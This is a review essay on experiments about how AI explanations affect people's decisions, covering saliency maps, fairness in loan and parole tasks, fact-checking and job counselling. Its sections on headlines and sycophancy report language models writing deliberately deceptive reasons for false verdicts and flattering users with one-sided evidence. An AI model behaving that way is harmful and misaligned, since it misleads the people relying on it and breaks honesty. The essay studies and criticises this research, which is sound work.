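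The models trained on the first version used the watermark. On similar pictures, they had a 92 per cent chance of ranking a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, but this fell to 79 per cent when the watermark no longer went with dogs. The other models did not depend on the watermark in this way, so an accurate map should have given it much more importance for the first models.

All five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP for images, highlighted the watermark whatever data the model was trained on, even if that data contained no watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training accounted for at most 3 per cent.

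The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds sharp boundaries in a picture and uses no information about the model. The methods also gave the watermark much less importance when the researchers stored bright areas as small numbers instead of large ones.

A developer who sees a highlighted watermark would probably conclude that the model uses it as a shortcut, which would be correct only for the first set of models. A doctor who sees a highlighted metal tube in a chest X-ray cannot tell whether the model relied on the tube or the highlight just reflects the tube's sharp edges.

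These maps could also strengthen the effect of salience on people. If a bright tube has already caught a doctor's eye, a highlight there may seem to confirm that the tube matters, although the doctor and the software may both have responded to the same contrast. This is only a possibility, because Clark and colleagues did not test how people read the maps. Their results also come from images. A table of debts and incomes has no edges, so errors in factor scores for loan applicants would have to arise in other ways.

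### Judging reasons by one's own expectations

If people cannot see whether an explanation is faithful, they must judge it some other way. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) suggest in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* that people compare it with the explanation they expected. Their data show which explanations people preferred, but their account of why is conjecture.

The researchers first had 40 people answer questions about short texts and explain their answers, either in writing or by highlighting words. Another 136 people then judged whether answers to eight such questions were correct. Half the answers were wrong. Depending on the group, people saw human highlights, highlights from one of two attribution methods, a highlight on the answer alone, an explanation written by a person or ChatGPT, an extract from the text, or no explanation. The researchers told everyone that an AI had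 produced the answers and explanations. Each explanation supported the answer shown, even when it was wrong.

People accepted 95 per cent of the correct answers and 48 per cent of the wrong ones. No type of explanation significantly changed how well they did. The table shows how often people judged the answers correctly. The two columns cannot be compared directly because the questions were different.

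| Questions used to test highlights | | Questions used to test text | |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 79% | No explanation | 73% |
| Human highlights | 72% | Written by a person | 77% |
| Answer alone highlighted | 72% | Written by ChatGPT | 68% |
| First attribution method (LRP) | 73% | Extract from the text | 68% |
| Second attribution method (integrated gradients) | 81% | | |

People's opinions of the explanations varied more than their results. On a five-point scale, they rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those from integrated gradients, even though the group with integrated gradients had the highest score. Participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so trusting it was bound to lower people's scores, and these correlations might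 disappear with a more accurate system.

Pafla and colleagues propose that people have an "explanation confirmation bias", meaning they like an explanation when it highlights the words they would have chosen themselves. They point out that people rated human highlights as better than those from integrated gradients only when the answer was correct, and argue that most readers would expect the same words in those cases. They also noticed the tendency in themselves while preparing the study. They report that people's comments in the bird experiment suggested that an explanation reassured them when it supported their own view, whether or not that view was right.

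But the researchers never asked participants which words they expected to see. Participants may instead have preferred human highlights because these led them quickly to the relevant sentence. People highlighted only a few words, while software highlights were often scattered across the text. Highlighting the answer alone also led participants to the right place quickly, and they found it about as helpful. Researchers could test this better by asking each participant to highlight the text first, then measuring whether the overlap with the explanation predicts how highly she rates it, including when her own answer is wrong.

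If the conjecture is correct, developers who choose explanations by user ratings would have an incentive to tell people what they already believe, as newspapers do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

### Showing gender or a proxy for it

When people hold mistaken beliefs about social groups, they may recognise that a reason is unfair and still act on it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied 350 laypeople who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers took the applicants from real lending records but added an invented gender or university to each profile, so that 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women in the data repaid on time. The AI learned to favour men.

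Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the university instead, which could be a women's college. A factor that stands in for another in this way is called a proxy. Among the first ten applicants, the AI approved three of the five men and two of the five women, whether participants saw gender or university. A common measure of fairness compares these rates:

parity = women's approval rate / men's approval rate = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67

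Equal treatment gives a parity of 1, and American anti-discrimination law treats a value below 0.8 as evidence of harm to the disadvantaged group.

People who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the AI's predictions, while their approval of men did not change significantly. This happened whether the explanation showed gender or university. Only people whose explanations showed gender noticed that the system was unfair, but they still became less fair themselves.

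Participants seem to have followed the AI's bias rather than acted only on their own stereotypes. Those who saw universities did not know the applicants' gender, and few would have had firm views about how graduates of a particular small college repay loans. Without explanations, some commented on whether they had heard of a college or thought it prestigious. With explanations, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". These examples don't show how common such reasoning was, but they suggest that some people thought less of a college because the explanation gave it a negative bar. When the explanation showed gender, participants' own stereotypes may also have influenced them, and the experiment can't separate that influence from the AI's.

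Explanations also made people more accurate, but this gain is misleading. The researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, so people who adopted the AI's bias scored better. The same would happen at a bank whose records reflect past discrimination.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the AI was biased, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Participants who received explanations then approved more women, but they were not significantly fairer than those who had received neither explanations nor a warning. The warning therefore mainly made up for the harm the explanations had done.

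The effect of biased reasons may last. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after the AI and its explanations were gone.

A display that draws attention to gender can also make people reject the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) had people predict occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI's recommendations. Some explanations highlighted words that revealed gender, and others highlighted words relevant to the job. According to Goyal and colleagues, highlighting gender made the AI seem less fair, and people who thought it less fair overruled it more often, including when this made the outcome less fair. For example, someone might see "she" highlighted beside a correct recommendation of "professor", decide that the system is sexist, and change the answer to "teacher".

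People in that experiment therefore corrected some of the AI's bias, but only because they trusted it less overall. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, people were more willing to follow the AI, including when its errors matched gender stereotypes. In both cases, the explanations changed how much people relied on the AI but didn't help them recognise which recommendations were wrong.

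The loan and occupation experiments differ in whether noticing unfairness made people resist the AI. This may be because the loan display gave several reasons besides gender. One participant predicted that a woman would pay late because the other negative factors still outweighed the positive ones.

### Warnings about bias in parole decisions

A display can show how biased an AI is, rather than why it made a recommendation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans, half Black and half white, who decided whether to grant parole. The researchers built the cases from real criminal records, but gave each criminal history equally often to Black and white candidates and to men and women. Participants decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations and a chart of the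 AI's supposed ethnic bias. The order of these conditions varied between participants.

The recommendations did not come from a real AI. The researchers set them to be right half of the time for every group, and used random numbers for the bias shown in the charts. The recommendations therefore contained no racial bias that people could correct or follow, so the experiment could show only whether a warning made people's own judgements fairer.

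For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference between accuracy for Black candidates and accuracy for white candidates. This difference was smallest with the charts, so they concluded that the charts had made people fairer. But participants also made more decisions with the charts, and the absolute difference shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even for someone with no bias.

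A person who makes eight decisions judges only four candidates of each race. Even if she is unbiased, she might get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap, so these chance differences do not cancel out when averaged across people. The table compares their results with the average gap that chance alone would produce if everyone had a 60 per cent chance of being right about every candidate, which is close to the actual accuracy in all three conditions.

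| Condition | Decisions | Gap from chance alone | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 19 points | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 14 points | 11.1 | 11.0 |

Chance alone could account for the whole decline. It would also explain why the gap between men and women fell just as much, although the charts showed only ethnic bias. The calculation above suggests that the different numbers of decisions did matter, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the experiment that they would not.

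The researchers also report that the charts helped people refuse parole to the right candidates. The average share of refused candidates who had reoffended was 45 per cent when people worked alone, 53 per cent with recommendations and 63 per cent with charts. These figures have a similar weakness, because half of the candidates had reoffended and people were right about 60 per cent of the time, so more than half of all refusals must have been correct in every condition. The average could be as low as 45 per cent only if people who refused few candidates pulled it down, and such people have more influence when everyone makes only eight decisions.

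The experiment therefore doesn't show that the charts reduced stereotyping, or that participants stereotyped candidates at all. Participants agreed with the recommendations about equally often with and without the charts. A fairer test would use the same number of decisions in every condition and record which group each participant treated more harshly.

### Why the average effect is close to zero

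Reviews of many experiments find that explanations have little overall effect on performance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than a hundred experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this result. But the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks and systems, which could hide an effect.

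An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues compared AI advice with and without explanations more directly. According to Pafla and colleagues, only nine of hundreds of studies met its requirements, and it found no significant effect. They cite one estimate of 0.07 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

An average effect close to zero could mean that explanations rarely change anything, or that they help in some cases and harm in others. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how the second can happen. Its experiment compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75 per cent of cases. With one display, people followed 67.8 per cent of the correct advice and successfully overruled 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice. Another display made people more compliant but no better at recognising errors.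 With it, they followed 77.4 per cent of the correct advice but successfully overruled only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice.

The effect on overall accuracy then depends on how often the AI is right:

accuracy = *p* × (share of correct advice followed) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong advice overruled)

Here *p* is the share of advice that is correct. The table applies the formula to AI systems of different quality, assuming that a system's quality doesn't change how people respond to correct advice or to incorrect advice.

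| AI is right | Accuracy, first display | Accuracy, second display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 61.8% | 66.9% | +5.1 points |
| 47% of the time | 55.1% | 55.1% | none |
| 25% of the time | 49.8% | 45.9% | −3.9 points |

In the middle row, the second display changes how people respond to both right and wrong advice but not their accuracy. Averaging experiments like those in the first and last rows in a meta-analysis would show almost no effect.

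The task also matters, and no single form of support was consistently best in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Explanations written by a language model worked best for logic problems in words. Showing the AI's estimated probabilities worked best for visual puzzles, though its lead there may have been due to chance.

Averages can hide even more about beliefs. Suppose one group of loan officers reads true reasons and learns that self-employed borrowers are safe, while another reads false ones and learns that they are risky. If the first group improves as much as the second gets worse, explanations will appear to have no effect on average, even though the two groups now hold opposite beliefs. To detect this, researchers have to report results separately for true and false reasons, and for people who started out right and those who started out wrong.

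## Experiments with explanations written by language models

The false reasons in the architecture experiment came from a language model, which can write a plausible reason for almost any answer. Factor scores only divide a prediction among facts already in the applicant's file, but a written explanation can add a claim about the world, for example that self-employed people in the region default twice as often as employees. The loan officer may learn something from that claim or be misled by it. If she has told the system what she thinks, the explanation can also address her reasons or simply repeat them.

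A language model's explanation need not match how the model reached its answer, so the model can start from a verdict and write reasons to fit it. It can often do the same for the opposite verdict, and researchers have used this ability to produce explanations for both sides of the same question.

### Reasons for false headlines

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared false verdicts accompanied by false reasons with false verdicts alone. The 1,192 American participants each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's feedback and could change their answer. About half saw only a verdict, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while the others also saw a reason. Half of the feedback was deliberately wrong,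 which participants learned only at the end.

The researchers produced the reasons by having GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each statement and keeping the best results. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and its deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32, so the verdict accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and adding reasons lowered it further. The reported coefficients for true headlines are −1.72 for the verdict and −0.72 for the reason. Because the regression includes interactions, these may be differences from the effects on false headlines, in which case the verdict lowered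 belief in true headlines by about 1.0 point and the reason lowered it by another 0.4.

The paper's title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones. Ratings did move further after deceptive explanations, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, and down three after a deceptive one. If most people's initial ratings were on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations had more room to change them, which could explain the larger shifts.

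People were less likely to accept a reason that did not support its verdict. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. To defend a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand, one explanation cited the network's support for Trump and its hiring of his former campaign manager. Both facts could be true without any plan to expand. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. There were only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations accompanied different headlines. Some of the difference may come from the headlines themselves.

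Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That would not help against a valid argument based on an invented fact, because readers can reject that only by checking the fact. Other forms of protection looked weak too. People who did better on a test of resisting their first intuition were not significantly less affected, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

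The trivia items seem to contain at least one labelling error. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines do not depend on this item, but they come from a model that is several generations old. None of the 2026 experiments in this section repeats the comparison between reasons and bare verdicts.

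### Convincing but wrong fact-checks

Language models also make unintentional mistakes, and *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people notice them. Participants, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One group had no help. The other groups saw either passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, in July and August 2023), both, or two ChatGPT texts, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT's single explanations gave the correct verdict on 78 per cent of the claims.

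| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People had almost the same overall accuracy with explanations (74 per cent) as with passages (73 per cent), but explanations cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. When the explanation was wrong, people who relied on it were less accurate.

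The 35 per cent figure alone does not show how much harm the wrong explanations did, because people without help already got about half of these claims wrong. The explanations added 14 points of error, but with 16 people per group and large differences between individuals, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The 19-point gap between explanations and passages is stronger evidence. The experiment also had no group that saw only ChatGPT's verdict, so it does not show whether the reasons misled people or whether they would have copied a verdict of "false" just as readily without any reasons.

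People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (41 per cent of cases). For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed it. This is further evidence that readers notice when an explanation's reasons do not support its verdict. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their wrong explanations will be harder to spot. The 2026 experiments in this section do not repeat this test.

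Arguments on both sides prevented much of the harm from incorrect explanations but also removed much of the benefit of correct ones. ChatGPT sometimes wrote a convincing case for the wrong side by inventing a detail. When arguing for a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it said he was third in career wins, but he was fifth.

### Agreement and the reasons that come with it

A chatbot can also entrench errors by agreeing with whatever the user already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate answers that agree with them higher. If a chatbot agrees with a loan officer, she could become surer of her view because another source supports it, or because of the reasons the chatbot gives.

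In the symptom-checker experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, agreement raised people's confidence far more than disagreement lowered it. Every recommendation came with reasons, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the reasons. It also did not test any particular language model, because the researchers wrote the advice themselves.

Their main question was whether a human-sounding voice would make the bias worse. Participants heard half the recommendations in a warm voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, machine-like one. Participants found the warm voice more trustworthy, but it did not measurably change how their confidence was affected by whether the advice agreed with them. The estimated difference between the voices was −0.05 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.33 to 0.24. With either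 voice, people made their final choice faster when the advice agreed with them, in about 2.6 seconds compared with 4.7 when it disagreed. The estimate for changes of diagnosis was too imprecise to rule out an effect of voice, because people switched only four times in 324 after the advice agreed with them.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) separated praise from evidence. They adapted Wason's puzzle so that the rule was "three even numbers" and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the examples. The 557 participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received two more examples, guessing and rating again after each. Every example fitted the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead participants without saying anything false.

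| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When GPT-5.1 chose its own examples, it had much the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise people's thinking but was not told which examples to choose. In this group, 11.8 per cent found the rule, so there is no sign that praise did more harm than the ordinary model's choice of examples. People given random examples mostly learned that they did not know the rule, which was true of 70 per cent of them. But 16 per cent of that group never gave a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose examples fitted their guess,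 so the 57-point fall may not be exact.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can happen to a perfect reasoner who does not realise how the chatbot chooses its examples. Suppose 100 people have seen 2, 4, 6. Each gives a 70 per cent probability to the rule "even numbers rising by two" and 30 per cent to "any even numbers". Seventy state the first guess and 30 the second. If the rule were "any even numbers", say one example in ten would happen to rise by two. The chatbot shows the first 70 people something like 8, 10, 12, and each now believes the wrong rule with probability

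0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.96

Of the other 30, 27 see an example that does not rise by two and reject the wrong rule. The remaining three happen to see one that does and, like the first 70, become 96 per cent sure of the wrong rule. The average belief in the wrong rule is 0.73 × 0.96 = 0.70, the same as before, even though 73 people have become much surer of it. Examples drawn from the true rule would have led about 90 of the 100 to reject the wrong one.

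A loan officer would run the same risk if she asked a chatbot for cases of self-employed borrowers who defaulted. Even if every case were real, she would not learn how often such borrowers default.

Experiments with political conversations also suggest that the selection of evidence matters more than praise. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants first stated their support for a policy such as gun control and how certain they were, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. One-sided facts accounted for the changes in attitude, while people's enjoyment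 came from validation. People also viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which more than 2,400 people either read about a conflict or asked a chatbot about one of their own. After sycophantic answers, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than after answers from a chatbot instructed to be critical or not to be sycophantic. This leaves open whether an ordinary chatbot makes people more stubborn than they would be alone.

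### When a sycophantic chatbot moved people the other way

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included people who did not chat with an AI. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as forecasting a company's earnings or choosing how much of three dollars to send to a stranger. After stating which way they were leaning, they either decided at once or first talked for a few minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The chatbot's instructions either imitated an ordinary consumer chatbot or asked for more support of the user's view.

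The ordinary version was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's first leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent had expected the choices to move apart. The more supportive version weakened the effect, but it did not push choices significantly further apart than having no chat.

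Someone who has considered only one side can still learn something new from a lopsided list. Suppose an officer is leaning towards refusing an applicant for four reasons. A chatbot lists five reasons to refuse, including those four, and three to approve. Most of the list supports her, but it gives her only one new reason to refuse and three to approve. In the number puzzle, by contrast, people whose examples all fitted their guess received no evidence that could count against it.

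The results from politics may be consistent with this. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models that Rathje and colleagues tested had no effect on political attitudes, and the changes came from models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree. Sycophancy therefore seems most likely to entrench a belief when the answer leaves out nearly everything on the other side.

The findings about decisions are encouraging but do not show that people's mistaken beliefs became weaker. Two people can converge because both adopt the chatbot's answer, whether or not it is right. Accuracy rose by a modest 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Confidence rose by about the same amount in all kinds of task, including those with no correct answer. An officer could make a more moderate decision and also be more certain that it was the best one.

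### Dialogues that weaken conspiracy beliefs

Conversations with a language model can also correct beliefs that people hold firmly. In 2024 experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. These reductions were unusually large and lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026), by the same researchers, investigated why the conversations had this effect.

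In the new experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. A model summarised the belief in a sentence, and they rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had a conversation in which the AI argued against the theory, and rated the same sentence again. The analysis included only people whose first rating was 50 or above. The researchers varied one feature of the procedure at a time, first with GPT-4 and then with GPT-5.2.

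| What people received | Model | People | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | GPT-4 | 333 | 10.9 points |
| Dialogue meant to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 127 | 11.6 |
| Dialogue about half as long | GPT-4 | 137 | 13.8 |
| Warning that the AI would try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 132 | 9.1 |
| Dialogue presented as a debate | GPT-4 | 131 | 11.9 |
| Dialogue without facts or arguments | GPT-4 | 129 | 3.8 |
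| Full dialogue | GPT-5.2 | 336 | 14.6 |
| One written message | GPT-5.2 | 364 | 11.8 |
| Chat about something else | GPT-5.2 | 203 | 1.4 |

Only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. In that version, GPT-4 still told people that their theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The remaining fall of 3.8 points roughly measures the effect of disagreement and rhetoric without evidence.

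That is about a third of the full effect, whereas a bare verdict produced about two-thirds of the effect on false headlines. The tasks and models differed, but a plausible reason for the gap is that few people have a settled opinion about an unfamiliar headline, so a verdict may be enough to persuade them. Someone who already has reasons for a belief may need to hear reasons against it before giving it up.

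The other comparisons are less precise. Each could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, which is over half of the full effect, so length or an apparently neutral source may still matter somewhat. The version without facts also removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail. The researchers replicated the benefit of the full dialogue with GPT-5.2 but tested the version without facts only with GPT-4.

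Other research supports the role of evidence. Costello and colleagues cite experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025) on elections in Canada and Poland, in which AI canvassers became much less persuasive when they could not use factual claims. In an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025), conspiracy beliefs fell by a comparable amount when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so deference to a machine cannot explain the whole effect. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief still fell by about 11 points among those with fairly low trust.

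Most participants still leaned towards their theory at the end. With GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23 per cent of those who began above the midpoint finished below it, compared with 1.5 per cent of those who talked about something else. The participants were volunteers in online studies, who may be less committed to such theories than the people who spread them.

### Why these reasons worked

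Conflicting SHAP scores moved confident property experts about 15 per cent of the way from zero to the score, and the conspiracy believers moved by a similar proportion. Their belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, which is 18 per cent of the way to "definitely false", or 16 per cent after subtracting the small change in the comparison group. This is a rough comparison, because euros and degrees of belief are different scales, but it gives no reason to think that experts are closed-minded and conspiracy believers are not. The clearer difference is that confident experts responded less to conflict than unsure ones, while people who were nearly certain of a conspiracy theory changed their minds about as much as those with more doubts.

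Specific evidence is the best-supported explanation for why people changed their minds. A person who thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave can learn that a horizontal rod held it out. But a negative score for a balcony does not address an expert's reasons for thinking that balconies raise prices. The experiments do not show how much it matters that the evidence was tailored to people's own arguments, because no group received strong evidence without tailoring. They also do not show that the evidence has to be true, since people believed the deceptive explanations of headlines, which also offered specific details.

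Length and the chance to object seem to matter less. The shorter dialogues worked at least as well as the full ones, although at almost 600 words they were still far longer than any list of factor scores. A single message, with no chance to reply, had an estimated 79 per cent of the full dialogue's effect (uncertainty range 58 to 101 per cent). Conversation might therefore add a good deal or nothing.

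The type of belief probably matters too. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory often relies on public claims that a well-informed opponent can answer. A property expert relies on years of sales that the AI system may never have seen, so she may be right to give its score little weight. People can also have good or bad reasons for ignoring an argument they have heard before. Having heard many counterarguments did not make the dialogues less effective, but people who had found those arguments weak changed their minds less.

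The conspiracy experiments also had no group that talked to an AI arguing for its theory, so we don't know whether agreement would have moved people further than disagreement did, as it had with the property experts. To make the experiments more comparable, researchers could give property experts a conflicting or confirming score, with or without written evidence such as recent sales of similar apartments. If the evidence narrowed the gap between their responses to conflicting and confirming scores, the lack of evidence would partly explain the experts' resistance.

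## Evidence from job counsellors and clinicians

Most participants in the experiments so far gave answers that affected only their own pay. Wan and colleagues tested explanations in a European public employment service, where counsellors assess real jobseekers. When someone registers, a counsellor must rate the person's risk of long-term unemployment (a year or more without work, against their will) as low, medium or high.

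From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres received an assessment and a risk score from a model that used 89 facts about each jobseeker and six about the job centre. At three centres, 77 counsellors saw only this prediction, while 79 counsellors at the other three also saw the six factors that SHAP ranked as most influential. When the model predicted a high risk, these counsellors saw only factors that raised it. Counsellors could keep the model's assessment or change it, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

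### Inferring a disagreement about graduates

Wan and colleagues did not ask the counsellors what they believed. They inferred it in three steps from decisions at the centres without explanations.

They first used LASSO, a type of regression that sets most weights to zero, to find a short list of facts that best predicted the model's assessments. Nine facts remained, including college education. College graduates were more likely than other people to get a high-risk prediction if the other eight facts were the same.

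Next they used the same method to find which facts predicted whether a counsellor would lower, keep or raise the model's assessment. College education had the largest weights, +0.464 for lowering an assessment and −0.389 for raising one.

Finally, they compared the lists and found only age and college education on both. Age was associated with keeping the model's assessment. Wan and colleagues concluded that the model linked a degree to a higher risk, while the counsellors thought a degree lowered it.

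The last step is open to doubt, because a counsellor who thinks a degree raises the risk by less than the model implies will also lower graduates' assessments. The earlier paper by Wan and colleagues on the same experiment contains a possible example. Jobseekers who received a benefit called the social integration subsidy were especially likely to end up with a high-risk assessment, yet counsellors also tended to lower the model's assessments of them. The counsellors may have agreed that recipients were at risk but thought the model's estimate was too high.

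### Worse decisions about graduates

The main results cover 5,728 high-risk predictions. "High" was the top category, so counsellors could only keep these predictions or lower them. A counsellor was right if she kept the prediction and the person stayed unemployed for a year, or if she lowered it and the person did not stay unemployed that long.

Counsellors with explanations were right 3.5 percentage points less often than counsellors without them when college education was not among the six factors, and 13.9 points less often when it was. The difference between these gaps is 10.4 points (95 per cent interval about 4.5 to 16.3). For the comparison with centres without explanations, the researchers used the cases in which the display would have listed college education.

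Most of the additional loss came from assessments that counsellors changed. The table shows differences in accuracy relative to one group, which is set to zero, calculated from the published regression.

| | Counsellor kept "high" | Counsellor lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations, other cases | 0 | −43.3 points |
| No explanations, college cases | −0.9 | −16.5 |
| Explanations, other cases | −2.4 | −41.0 |
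| Explanations, college cases | −8.2 | −35.7 |

Counsellors were generally right much less often when they lowered an assessment than when they kept it. For graduates, this gap was only about 16 points at the centres without explanations, so the counsellors there seem to have had some idea which graduates would find work. At the centres with explanations, it was about 28 points.

Wan and colleagues attribute the loss to causal overattribution, or giving too much weight to whatever stands out. A counsellor might see a degree listed as a risk, find this absurd, and lower the assessment without studying the rest of the record. Without the display, she would have to find her own reasons, and might lower the assessment only for graduates with good prospects. The results fit this account, but the researchers did not record what counsellors read.

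Compared with the effect of explanations in other cases, showing the conflicting factor also raised confidence by 0.17 points among counsellors who kept the assessment and lowered it by 0.16 points among those who changed it. Those who overruled the model did so despite their doubts, which were justified because these were poor decisions.

Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* that explanations had a negligible effect on the quality of decisions in the experiment as a whole. The harm in decisions about graduates either disappeared in the average or was partly a chance result in one subgroup. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022), a field study at a multinational fashion company, also suggests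 that people may perform worse with an algorithm they can interpret.

### Familiar and unfamiliar reasons

In the earlier paper, Wan and colleagues tested whether counsellors felt more confident when an explanation matched their own ideas. They identified the seven facts, including age and previous long-term unemployment, that best predicted the counsellors' final assessments, and counted how many of the six displayed factors were among those seven. The table shows average confidence when none matched and when at least four did.

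| | No match | Four or more matches |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Explanations | 3.63 | 3.77 |

The effect of explanations on confidence was 0.28 points more favourable when the factors matched, which the researchers see as confirmation bias. But nearly all of this difference comes from cases with no match, where explanations lowered confidence by 0.25 points. When four or more factors matched, explanations raised it by only 0.03. Unfamiliar reasons seem to have unsettled counsellors more than familiar ones reassured them, whereas with the symptom checker, agreement had the larger effect.

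The matches are also an uncertain measure of the counsellors' own ideas. A counsellor could leave the model's assessment unchanged as the final one, so some of the seven facts may reflect the model's reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the final assessments combine human and machine judgement, but assume they are close to the counsellors' own views.

A second analysis counted how many displayed factors matched the facts that led counsellors to raise or lower their assessments. Confidence was again higher when more factors matched. However, the paper counts a match whenever the factor is the same, even if its direction differs. If the display lists college education as a risk and a counsellor lowers a graduate's assessment because of that education, this counts as a match in the 2022 paper but as a conflict in the later one. The second analysis therefore cannot show that agreement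 made counsellors more confident.

### How far six job centres can settle the question

Because of technical limits, the researchers assigned whole centres to the two conditions rather than individual counsellors. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if the actual choice produced the largest apparent harm of all 20, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The published *p*-value for the 10.4-point effect is below 0.001, but the paper mentions no adjustment for possible similarity between cases from the same centre. One of the three centres without explanations handled 62 per cent of that group's registrations.

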